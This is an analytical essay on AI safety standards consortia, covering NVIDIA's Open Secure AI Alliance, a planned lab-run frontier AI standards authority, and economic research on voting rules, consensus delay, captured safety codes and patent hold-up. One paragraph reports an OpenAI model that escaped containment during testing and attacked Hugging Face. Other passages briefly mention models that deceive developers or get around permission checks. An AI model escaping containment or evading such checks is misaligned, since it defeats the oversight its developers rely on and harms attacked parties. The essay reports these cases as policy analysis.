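Sometimes all the companies in an industry want a shared standard, for instance because it would enlarge the market, though they may still argue about whose design to use. They may also all prefer to compete with incompatible designs, if each expects to win. In other cases, companies disagree about whether to be compatible at all, and Besen and Farrell found that either side may get its way. A market leader often has the most to lose from compatibility, since it already has the customers that a smaller company wants to reach.

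An AI company has little reason to fight over a list of risks, because hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on how its developer classifies risks. But when a test is used to decide which models are fit for release, a developer that expects its own models to do well on one version and badly on another has good reason to fight for the first, or to set up a rival body.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

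The alliance launched on 27 July 2026 with more than 35 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, Dell and HPE, but without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. In September, The Stack still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as non-members.

The absences fit the alliance's premise that AI security depends on open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* compares open AI security with the open-source software that much of the economy already uses. The alliance argues that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own infrastructure.

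The alliance's best example of the value of open-weight models is an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to repel the attacker. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped containment during testing. Red Hat, an alliance member, concluded that open weights had been "critical to resolving the threat".

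The incident is good evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse to look at malicious code. It doesn't establish that the model must have open weights, because a closed lab could give vetted defenders a less restricted version. Attackers can download open-weight models too, and the alliance's website doesn't address that objection. A consortium that included OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have debated both points before adopting the premise.

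At the launch, NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a framework meant to make AI agents easier to test, trace, audit and govern, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). NVIDIA is the founder of that code, but the alliance's first draft guidance has several authors. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* credits contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members with writing the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan for companies to report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially and learn from each other's mistakes.

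SAFE would require participants to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The proposed deadlines include 72 hours for notifying customers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If NVIDIA joined and reported embarrassing failures in its own products, that would be better evidence of a public-spirited motive than donating code that helps sell chips.

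On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) called the previous arrangement "a little troubling" because a single company largely directed the group. He expected the move to make other companies more comfortable about contributing code and research, and wondered why NVIDIA hadn't started the alliance there.

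Under Lerner and Tirole's model, NVIDIA may have thought at first that the project was attractive enough to need no outside host, then found that potential contributors wanted reassurance. The timing gives this explanation only limited support. Membership had passed 100 by 4 August and 120 a week later, so companies were joining quickly while NVIDIA was still in charge. But joining may have required little commitment, and a neutral host could matter more when companies decide whether to contribute code or follow SAFE. The Linux Foundation had also been a partner since the launch, so NVIDIA may have planned the transfer from the start.

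The Linux Foundation also differs from the host in the model. It offers a project neutral management but does not vouch for its quality by hosting it, so users can infer little from the transfer about whether NVIDIA's ideas work. The transfer resembles a concession more than an endorsement, because NVIDIA gives up some control to make the project more attractive.

The size of that concession depends on the alliance's rules. The Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the alliance's arrival on 14 September, but no public charter was evident by early December. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether NVIDIA has one vote among many, a guaranteed seat, or control over which drafts are discussed.

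The alliance could entrench one way of describing an AI system. On its website, it divides an agent into seven layers, from the model through identity checks and enforcement to a "trusted foundation" that includes hardware, and argues that too much safety discussion has focused on the model alone. This is a sensible way to think about a hacked or malfunctioning agent, but most of the layers concern what an agent may do and how to stop it, and none covers how a developer trains a model to have safe aims. If SAFE sorted its incident reports by these layers, an investigator might record that a permission check failed and never ask why the model tried to get around it.

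### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI has confirmed the plan on the record, The Straits Times reported, but most other details come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, a technology news site. According to its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, some of them described talks that began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had made a public proposal in July.

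By 24 September, the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. This too comes from anonymous sources, in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which also gave the authority's tentative name. No launch was evident by early December.

The companies' model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. An AI body without government backing couldn't compel anyone to join, and antitrust law would limit the agreements its members could make.

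The labs originally wanted something closer to the real FINRA. Stan, summarising The Information's report, writes that they sought federal oversight until a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. If the anonymous accounts are right, the founders first tried for the strictest host available, then settled for one they would run themselves. Lerner and Tirole's basic model doesn't cover this sequence because the founder in it chooses only once. The labs may have believed that the public wouldn't trust a body without government supervision. They may also have wanted the law to bind their competitors, a motive the model leaves out.

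Approval from a body that the labs run may not persuade many people. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. The labs could respond with concessions, such as appointing independent board members, publishing test results or giving the body real power to fine them. By late September, nobody had announced any of these or said what enforcement powers the body would have.

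Some commentators prefer a private body to a government one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. Independence would limit the founders' votes, but the new body would very likely start from the safety systems they already use, so they would still influence the base text.

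Governments have also stayed involved through the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One open question is how the planned authority would fit with the commitment.

Besides release tests and auditor certification, the reported plan includes standards for reporting safety incidents. The release tests would entrench a list of dangerous capabilities for developers to look for, and the reporting standards would entrench a definition of an incident. Auditor certification could be the hardest to undo, because auditors who had paid to learn the labs' methods would have their own reasons to defend those methods.

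The word "frontier" in the name matters as much as any of these. It usually refers to the most capable models, but the founders had not published a definition by late September. They could define it by the computing power used to train a model, its scores on certain tests, or a committee's list. A high threshold might cover only the founders and a few large competitors, while a low one would bring in smaller companies, which would then have to pay for tests and audits that larger companies had designed.

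Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to fear exclusion. Once they release a model, other people can run copies that the developer can't monitor, update or recall. If the authority required developers to monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it after an incident, no open-weight release could comply. Buyers, insurers or regulators might then treat open models as unsafe by default, and the founders would gain because open models compete with theirs. But such a rule also has a serious safety justification, since a dangerous model is a bigger problem if nobody can withdraw it. The best check on the founders' motives would be whether they accepted other proof of safety from open-weight developers, such as stricter testing before release.

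### Whether the two bodies are fighting a standards war

In a standards war, rival groups of companies back incompatible designs, and each tries to make its own the common standard. NVIDIA's alliance and the three labs' planned authority meet some of the conditions for one, since different companies lead them and their commercial interests conflict. Cheap, capable open-weight models help a chip seller and hurt a company that charges for access to closed ones. In Besen and Farrell's terms, the two sides may not want the same form of competition, since the alliance wants security tools to work with any model, while the closed labs can earn more if customers trust only theirs.

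But the designs don't conflict yet. The alliance has an agent framework and a draft incident scheme, while the authority hasn't published any text. A company could run NOOA, report incidents through SAFE and still submit its models to the authority's release tests. The companies are also less neatly divided than the two membership lists suggest. Microsoft joined NVIDIA's alliance, but it works with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the Coalition for Secure AI and the Frontier Model Forum.

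A standards war could most easily start over incident reporting, because both bodies plan to set rules for it. Different deadlines would be a nuisance, but a company could meet both by following the shorter one. If the bodies used incompatible categories, however, the pool of reports would split, and network effects would favour the larger part. A regulator could also end the war early by accepting only one format.

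Some competition between the two might be healthy. Van Wegberg (2003) argued that rival standards coalitions can make products less compatible but can also reduce failures inside each coalition, such as members deliberately delaying a decision. If SAFE stalls because a member keeps objecting, a working scheme from the labs would put pressure on it to finish. A group that objected to the labs' definition of an incident could also take its reports elsewhere, provided enough other companies were already reporting there.

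## Who can change the text once a consortium owns it

When a founder donates its framework to a consortium, the other members gain the right to rewrite it. Whether they succeed depends on who holds formal control through the consortium's rules on votes, vetoes, board seats and chairs. It also depends on who holds informal control through writing or editing the first draft, paying staff to attend meetings, and having expertise and a good reputation.

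A founder can give up nearly all formal control of the text and still keep most of its informal control. Its engineers know why each category is in the text, and their employer pays for the hours they spend defending it. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 2002 estimate that a medium or large company that uses technology spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, counting salaries, travel and fees. Companies that contribute technology may spend considerably more. Those with the most at stake are the most willing to pay, so they tend to be over-represented.

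Chairs have some of both kinds of control. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, the chair of a working group decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus". That means well over 51 percent support among active participants, but the IETF doesn't formally define it, so the chair has to judge how much an objection matters.

### How one vote in fifteen can be enough

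Suppose fifteen companies have one vote each, and the founder's base text divides AI systems into four parts. Nine members would prefer to divide them by stage of development, but the founder and five others disagree. The nine win under simple majority rule, but if changes need two thirds of the votes, the nine are one vote short and the founder's division stays.

If the consortium had started with the other division, it would have kept that one too, because the founder's side has only six votes. With the same fifteen opinions, the consortium would therefore keep whichever text came first.

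The number of allies that the founder needs falls quickly as the rule gets stricter:

| Rule for changing the text | What blocks a change | Allies the founder needs |
|---|---|---|
| More than half vote yes | 8 members don't vote yes | 7 |
| At least two thirds vote yes | 6 members don't vote yes | 5 |
| At least two thirds vote yes and no more than a quarter vote no | 4 members vote no | 3 |
| Everyone votes yes | 1 member doesn't vote yes | 0 |

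OASIS Open uses the third rule, including for the Coalition for Secure AI. Many standards bodies also aim for consensus, which ISO defines as requiring "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. A founder that wrote the text and built products around it can plausibly claim to be an important part. If the chair agrees, the founder can block a change for as long as it keeps objecting, even if it has only one vote in fifteen.

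A founder may not need a strict rule to keep its text if its critics disagree about what should replace it. Suppose five of the other fourteen companies want to organise the text by stage of development, five by type of attacker and four by type of harm. All fourteen rank the founder's four-part division second because their staff already know it. In a vote between the founder's text and any one replacement, the replacement gets at most five votes, so the founder's text survives under simple majority rule even though only the founder ranks it first.

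Unless the founder has a veto, this protection fails if all fourteen prefer every replacement to the founder's text, because the first replacement they vote on will pass easily. The rules also protect whatever is in the base text, including parts the founder has come to regret.

### Why consensus is slow and whom delay favours

Farrell and Simcoe model a consensus process as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Two companies each propose a standard, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. They can't compromise, and neither can pay the other to concede. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because competitors who pay each other to agree may break antitrust law.

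The winner gets *W* times the quality of the chosen proposal, and the loser gets *L* times that quality. Both therefore prefer a better standard, but *W* is larger than *L*, so each would rather win. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If winning is worth 50 percent more than losing to an equally good proposal, *v* is 0.5.

A company with a better proposal holds out longer because it has more to gain from winning, while what it gets by conceding depends on the other company's proposal. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, the company with the worse proposal always concedes first, so the better one wins. The case for consensus is that this happens even if no committee member can judge quality.

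The price is delay. If quality, *q*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the model's general formula implies that a company will hold out for

−(*v*/*r*) × ln(1 − *q*²/100) years,

where *r* is the annual rate at which companies discount future benefits and ln is the natural logarithm. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the waits are as follows:

| Quality of the losing proposal | Wait if winning is worth 10% more | Wait if winning is worth 50% more |
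|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 month | 6 months |
| 6 | 5 months | 27 months |
| 8 | 12 months | 61 months |

The process works worst when both proposals are good. With a large vested interest, a proposal of quality 9 takes five years to defeat one of quality 8, and both companies might have preferred to toss a coin at the start. Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral member who knows nothing about the proposals can often improve matters by letting the companies argue for a while and then choosing at random. In the 50 percent example, the best time to step in is after about 17 months. By then, any proposal of quality below 5 has dropped out, and further screening would not justify the delay.

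All this assumes that neither company benefits from a standard until they agree. If a consortium already uses the founder's base text, however, the founder keeps receiving the winner's benefits during the argument. Suppose its text has a quality of 6 and everyone knows that a proposed replacement has a quality of 8. With *v* at 0.5 and *L* at 1, the founder gets 9 units by keeping its own text and 8 by accepting the better one. It will refuse any replacement with a quality below 9, however long the argument lasts, because it loses nothing by waiting. Meanwhile, the challengers have to work with a text they think is worse. If *v* were only 0.1, the founder would accept anything better than 6.6.

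Delay may also strengthen the founder's position, since vested interests grow as more products depend on a text. In another equilibrium of the model, everyone expects one company to set the standard, so that company never concedes and its rival gives up immediately. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had this status in computing, and AT&T in American telecommunications. Rivals of such a company have no reason to develop alternatives, so members who want to replace its text may have no other draft to adopt.

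In practice, stalling carries some risk for founders. Members may leave, and an accident of a kind the founder kept out of the text would embarrass it. Committees can also escape deadlock by including both options. In the 1980s, one committee ended a dispute over a computer modem standard by putting two protocols in the same document. This solution works better for a list of risks, which can easily have two sets of headings, than for a release test, because developers will choose the version they expect to pass.

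### Commercial stakes and famous names at the IETF

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether commercial conflict slows a consensus process. The IETF suited the study because it archives its drafts and emails, and because its private-sector participants rose quickly, from about half of the total in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001.

Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio for each working group, the share of email domains on the group's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations. His sample contained 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. The main estimates used the drafts that the IETF later published.

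A busy or highly technical group might be slow for reasons unrelated to commercial conflict. To account for this, Simcoe compared drafts that the IETF endorses as standards with drafts that it publishes only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same review process. Companies have little reason to fight over a document without an endorsement, so its delays show how long the routine work takes.

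Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with an unendorsed document. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the 1990s, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. Proposed standards took 774 days on average. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track. All three estimates show a delay, but its size is uncertain.

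The delays were greatest for standards close to applications, where companies were introducing new products fastest. By that pattern, a consortium would argue longer over AI agents than over data storage. Standards with authors from universities and non-profits also took about three to six months longer. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade, since they can't offer a patent licence or support on another committee. An academic who wants a consortium to add a neglected risk would also have less to offer in return.

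None of this means founders win. Simcoe measured how long agreement took, and most of the documents were new standards rather than changes to one company's text. But if a consortium is amending a text already in use, the old version stays in place during the eight extra months of argument.

The effect of reputation is harder to study, because respected engineers may also write better proposals. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a way to separate the effect of reputation from the quality of the proposal. The IETF announces each new draft by email. Between 2000 and 2003, when its clerical staff were overwhelmed before meetings, they often replaced some authors' names in these emails with "et al." Readers then had to open the draft to see the full list on its front page.

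Simcoe and Waguespack studied 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group. Drafts with a chair's name visible in the announcement were about ten percentage points more likely to be published than other drafts, which had a baseline of only 5.5 percent. Hiding the name behind "et al." removed 6.6 points of that advantage, after allowing for the effect of "et al." on ordinary authors. About two thirds of the benefit of having a chair as an author therefore came from readers seeing the name. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three quarters.

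The comparison depends on just 127 drafts in which a chair's name was hidden. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for authors' earlier publications, the effect of hiding a chair's name disappeared, but hiding the name of someone with many publications still hurt a draft. Readers were responding to something about the authors, but it may have been their publication record rather than their position as chair.

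A chair's name probably helps a draft by drawing attention to it. The IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and drafts that hid a chair's name were mentioned on fewer mailing lists. Hiding names made no difference for 1,326 drafts on working groups' planned agendas, which people were going to read anyway.

A founder's text is more like a planned draft, since every member has a reason to read it. The fame of the founder's engineers probably adds little to the attention it gets. Fame gives them an advantage when they propose something new, while an unknown engineer at a small company may struggle to get anyone to read an amendment. A consortium could reduce this advantage with little effort by assigning a reviewer to every proposal.

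### Influence from outside the committee

Some of the work of changing a text happens before the committee meets. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) has written technical specifications for mobile networks since 1998. Many of its members also belonged to other industry groups, some to dozens. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) describes how members could use those groups to build support for a proposal, settle the trade-offs with other important companies, and bring 3GPP a polished version. This saves the committee time, but a company outside those groups may first see a proposal too late to rally support for an alternative.

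Leiponen found that companies with many connections to other members through such groups were more influential inside 3GPP, even after she controlled for their size, patents and private alliances. But the data covered a single period, so she couldn't tell whether the connections produced the influence or influential companies joined more groups.

*Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) followed companies over time and used two events that changed their connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. Taking part in outside consortia increased a company's contributions to new specifications, and the connections it made there helped it get changes accepted to specifications already in progress. A founder starts at the center of the committees, and the 2006 version of *Competing through cooperation* found that companies gained further influence through change requests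 once they held that position.

Most 3GPP members weren't trying to steer the outcome. Leiponen thinks they probably attended to learn where the technology was going. This matters when counting votes in an AI consortium, because only ten of a hundred listed members may ever propose an amendment. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic can discuss a draft in the Frontier Model Forum before any of them takes it to the Coalition for Secure AI. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, see a problem with such groups when they aren't truly open to everyone the standard affects.

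Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, compared patents that companies claimed were essential to W-CDMA, a radio technology for third-generation mobile phones, with similar patents that nobody had claimed as essential. Technically important patents were more likely to be claimed as essential, but the owner's heavy involvement in writing the standard was a stronger predictor.

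That result could arise because companies that attend meetings steer the standard towards their inventions, or because they learn where it is heading and invent what it will need. Companies also decide for themselves which patents to claim, and those that attend may claim more freely. An older study of standards committees by Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu (1990), which Leiponen summarises, also suggests that companies influence the outcome. Proposals were more likely to win when the companies behind them were larger and made more written contributions, while technical superiority didn't seem to matter.

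The studies of the IETF and of mobile-phone standards support the idea that informal control gives people influence, but they don't show that this influence lasts. They measure outcomes such as whose proposals get accepted and how long acceptance takes. None follows a founder's clause for twenty years to see whether anyone managed to remove it.

### Two captured safety codes

In two American court cases, companies used a respected safety body to keep out a competitor's product, and the Supreme Court ruled against the side responsible each time.

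*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings. Builders had mostly used steel conduit, but Indian Head made it from PVC, a plastic, and proposed that the National Fire Protection Association approve PVC conduit in the 1981 edition of the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law with few changes, and insurers and inspectors also relied on it.

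One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, but a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting could still reject it, and anyone who joined the association in time could vote. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

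Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which concluded that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The jury in the later lawsuit also found that no rule had been broken, and that Allied Tube had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that the company had subverted the consensus process. A member can therefore subvert a consensus process while following its formal rules, even if the member's concerns are partly sincere.

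The exclusion didn't last. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code, before the Supreme Court heard the case. Hovenkamp (2026) says in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that the association reversed itself under antitrust threat and that use of plastic conduit then grew rapidly. The three-year revision cycle probably also helped, since it gave Indian Head regular chances to try again.

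*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's safety code for boilers, which requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the requirement. The society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who answered it without consulting the full subcommittee, as he could if he treated the reply as unofficial. The reply, on the society's stationery, suggested that a delay could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's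 salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

Hydrolevel found out and complained in 1972. The society then wrote that the code didn't prohibit time delays, though James, who had become the subcommittee's chairman, helped with the wording. The official exclusion had lasted little more than a year, but Hydrolevel still met resistance from customers. It sued, and the Supreme Court held the society responsible for what its volunteers had done in its name.

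The wording of the boiler code didn't change during the affair. Control over its interpretation was enough, and Hardin, who worked for an insurer, had no competing product to sell. An AI consortium will also have to answer questions about its text, such as whether a particular filter counts as the required control. If the founder's engineers usually answer them, the founder can keep influencing how the text is interpreted even after losing every vote on its wording.

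Both cases count against the claim that capture is permanent. Each exclusion ended within about six years, after a company's complaint started the process. But correcting the text didn't undo the harm in the market. The two cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous only as a result of someone discovering what had happened and being able to afford years of litigation, and captures that nobody noticed can't appear in the law reports.

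### When rivals check one another

The best reply to all these worries is that a consortium's members compete. If Google's draft describes a control in a way that only Google's cloud service can easily satisfy, Microsoft and Amazon have engineers who will notice and a financial reason to object. On this view, competitors catch the problems that neutral experts would otherwise have to catch. The founder's informal advantages also shrink when several other companies can pay full-time staff and already have their own frameworks.

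The conduit vote gives this reply some support, since the plastic side had persuaded an expert panel and came within four votes of winning against a meeting full of recruits. It also shows the reply's main weakness, because Allied Tube and the other steel companies competed every day yet voted together against plastic, which threatened them all. Farrell and Simcoe note that members of a standards body might use it to exclude a new technology that would destroy their profits. Fear of antitrust law discourages blatant attempts, but outsiders may find it hard to tell a technical objection from a commercial one.

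AI developers could have a similar common interest. Suppose someone proposes a test that every frontier model is likely to fail and that would delay each company's next release by three months. The labs might oppose it for good reasons, bad ones, or both, and their rivalry wouldn't show which. A security firm or a bank on the same committee would have less reason to join them, so the check works better when members come from different industries.

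Rivals also accept text they dislike when objecting would take more effort than it would save. A company that finds the founder's categories slightly awkward will usually put up with them and save its influence for a clause about its own products. If fourteen members all reason like this, a mediocre structure can survive even if only the founder supports it. Members with interests in several committees may also trade votes, each accepting the other's preferred text.

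Indian Head and Hydrolevel fought back because the standards kept their products out of the market. Companies usually have no such reason to object when a framework leaves out a threat. If it omits models that deceive their developers, only members that sell tests for deception could lose sales, and the people such a model might harm don't have a vote.

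## Hold-up and what a founder could demand after adoption

Hold-up means demanding better terms after others have made investments that are only worthwhile if they stay. A founder could demand money, data or support on some other question. This goes further than winning every vote on its text, which a founder may do only to keep the text unchanged. Farrell, Hayes and colleagues (2007), in *Standard Setting, Patents, and Hold-Up*, trace the problem to companies committing themselves before they negotiate, which lets one side capture part of the gains from the other's investment.

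*An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up* (Galetovic, Haber and Levine, 2015) gives the example of a mine whose only road out crosses a mountain pass. The owner of the pass promises a reasonable toll, and the miner spends heavily on shafts and equipment. Once the mine is producing ore, the owner finds a pretext, such as heavier trucks than expected, to raise the toll until the miner can cover only the running costs. A miner who expects this may never dig, so the threat of hold-up can do harm even if nobody carries it out.

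### How a price limit of 2 becomes 22

Suppose a design is worth 2 more per unit to a manufacturer than a free rival. Before the manufacturer chooses, the owner can charge at most 2 per unit, because at any higher price the manufacturer would take the rival. Once the manufacturer has built its production line around the design, switching would cost it 20 per unit. It will then pay up to 22 to stay, 2 for the design's merits and 20 to avoid switching, even though the owner has not improved the design.

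The owner may not get the full 22. If the two sides split the gains from a deal evenly, the royalty rises from 1 to 11. And if each unit brings in only 15 more than it costs to make, the manufacturer will stop production at any royalty above 15.

Lock-in can occur without anyone exploiting it. QWERTY typists would need time to retrain, but nobody collects a fee from them. In the example, manufacturers aren't locked in while the design is free, because they would choose it again. Once the royalty passes 2, they would choose the rival if they could start over, but they stay until the royalty reaches 22. Hold-up can therefore lock people in to a design that was the best when they chose it.

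### Essential patents and the promises that go with them

Most research on hold-up in standards concerns standard-essential patents, which anyone following a standard must infringe or license. Hundreds or even thousands of patents cover standards such as Wi-Fi (Contreras, 2019, *Much Ado About Hold-Up*). An owner who wins an injunction, a court order to stop infringing, can block sales of a whole product over one small part of it. *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) uses bargaining theory to show that this threat pushes royalties above what the technology and the strength of the patent would justify. The overcharge is especially large for weak patents on minor features.

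Standards bodies have two main defences against hold-up. A disclosure duty requires members to reveal relevant patents while the group can still choose something else, which is when the limit in the example is 2. A licensing duty requires the owner to promise fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND or RAND) terms, which is meant to keep the limit at 2 after everyone has invested.

*A NAASTy alternative to RAND pricing commitments* argues that "reasonable" is so poorly defined that some patent owners may promise to license on reasonable terms believing the promise to be empty. Economists typically want the price to reflect a technology's benefits before adoption and to exclude switching costs, but they rarely explain how to calculate it once adopters have spent money on the technology. American courts have moved towards the economists' view. *The Role of Antitrust in Preventing Patent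 Holdup* (Shapiro and Lemley, 2020) cites *Ericsson v. D-Link*, a 2014 appeals court decision which held that a reasonable royalty reflects an invention's value before it entered the standard. Companies have still fought long legal battles over such promises, including the one Qualcomm made for third-generation mobile phones.

### The Rambus case

Rambus develops computer memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers. Its founders applied for a patent on a faster memory design in 1990, and in February 1992 the company joined JEDEC, the body that was standardising memory chips. JEDEC approved the SDRAM standard in 1993. Rambus left in 1996, and JEDEC approved a faster successor, DDR, in 1999.

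That year, Rambus began telling manufacturers that chips following the two standards infringed its patents. It claimed patent rights over two technologies in SDRAM and four in DDR. Some manufacturers agreed to pay and others went to court. The standards came to cover 90 percent of this type of memory produced, so manufacturers couldn't easily avoid the patents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, decided in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC by concealing its patent interests. It capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25 percent for SDRAM and 0.5 percent for DDR for three years, and at zero after that. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008).

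The FTC had found that if Rambus had been open about its patents, JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or have demanded a promise of reasonable licensing, but it couldn't establish which. The court assumed that keeping out other technologies would have harmed competition. But if JEDEC would have picked Rambus's technologies anyway, the deception only let Rambus charge more, and the court held that a lawful monopolist who deceives others to raise its price isn't thereby monopolising. By that reasoning, an owner who lies to get 22 instead of 2 doesn't violate this part of antitrust law if users would have chosen its design anyway.

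The D.C. Circuit also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. The written policy covered patents and pending applications, but the FTC's case seemed to depend on amendments that Rambus hadn't yet filed. Both sides agreed that Rambus held no patent essential to any JEDEC standard at the time of its last JEDEC meeting. Another court had already criticized the policy for "a staggering lack of defining details."

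A consortium that wants protection from its founder's patents should therefore specify what members must disclose and when, because a court may refuse to fill gaps in the rules. Culley, Dhanani and Dolmans argue in *Learning from Rambus* that antitrust law should instead impose a "duty to alert" manufacturers in some cases. Rambus was also an ordinary member. A founder that supplied the text everyone else is editing would find it harder to explain why it had not disclosed a patent covering its contents.

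### The dispute over how common hold-up is

Galetovic and colleagues tested whether hold-up slows innovation. They reasoned that if it does, products that rely on essential patents should improve and get cheaper more slowly than others. They used American price data from 1997 to 2013, adjusted for quality and inflation. On average, the prices of seven kinds of standards-reliant electronics fell by 14 percent a year. Laptop prices fell by 31 percent a year, television prices by 19 percent and telephone equipment prices by 10 percent. Prices of new cars, which contain thousands of patents but rely less on shared standards, fell by less than 3 percent a year. Electricity prices barely changed, in an industry the researchers treated as a textbook case of hold-up.

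Electronics may simply improve faster than cars, so they also compared computers with one another. From 2004 to 2013, prices fell by about 25 percent a year for laptops and desktops and by 14 percent a year for larger multi-user computers, which depend much less on shared standards.

Galetovic and colleagues' best test used *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision that made injunctions harder to get. If patent owners had been holding back the electronics industry, electronics prices should have started falling faster after the decision, relative to prices in other industries. They found no sign of this.

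But falling prices can't rule out every kind of hold-up. Suppose a television would cost $1,000 with fair royalties but costs $1,100 because of excessive ones. If both prices fall by 14 percent, they will be $860 and $946 a year later. Buyers are still paying 10 percent too much, but the price has fallen just as fast. The test detects hold-up only if the hold-up slows innovation or gets worse over time. Many theorists claim that hold-up slows innovation, so the results count against their claim.

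Contreras compares hold-up to Ebola, where the absence of an epidemic may mean that precautions are working. He also thinks debating how common hold-up is has become fruitless, because a court can judge one company's conduct without knowing how often others do the same. Shapiro and Lemley call the argument that hold-up is rare or unproven "specious". They list a decade of reforms that reduced it, including the *eBay* decision and a 2015 rule change at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that restricted injunctions by owners of essential patents. But Galetovic and Haber believe the theory is logically flawed and fits the evidence poorly.

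The dissenters give good reason to doubt that hold-up seriously harms whole industries. But their averages can't show whether a particular founder could overcharge the members of its consortium, because that depends on what the founder controls.

### What free licences cover

A founder can't charge a royalty for guidance that it has already licensed to everyone for free. But the Coalition for Secure AI uses two open licences with very different patent terms: CC BY 4.0 for documents and data, and Apache 2.0 for code and models.

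CC BY 4.0 lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material, provided they credit the source and indicate any changes. The licensor can stop distributing the material but can't cancel the licence of someone who follows its terms. The licence expressly excludes patents and trademarks. Suppose a Coalition paper recommends a method for detecting poisoned training data, and the company that wrote the paper has patented the method. CC BY 4.0 would let anyone reprint the paper but would give them no right to use the method.

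Under Apache 2.0, each contributor grants a free licence to the patents that its own contribution infringes, either alone or combined with the project it was submitted to. Anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses the patent licence. The licence doesn't cover patents belonging to companies that contributed nothing. It also applies only to the licensed software, so a company that reads the Coalition's paper and writes its own program can't rely on it.

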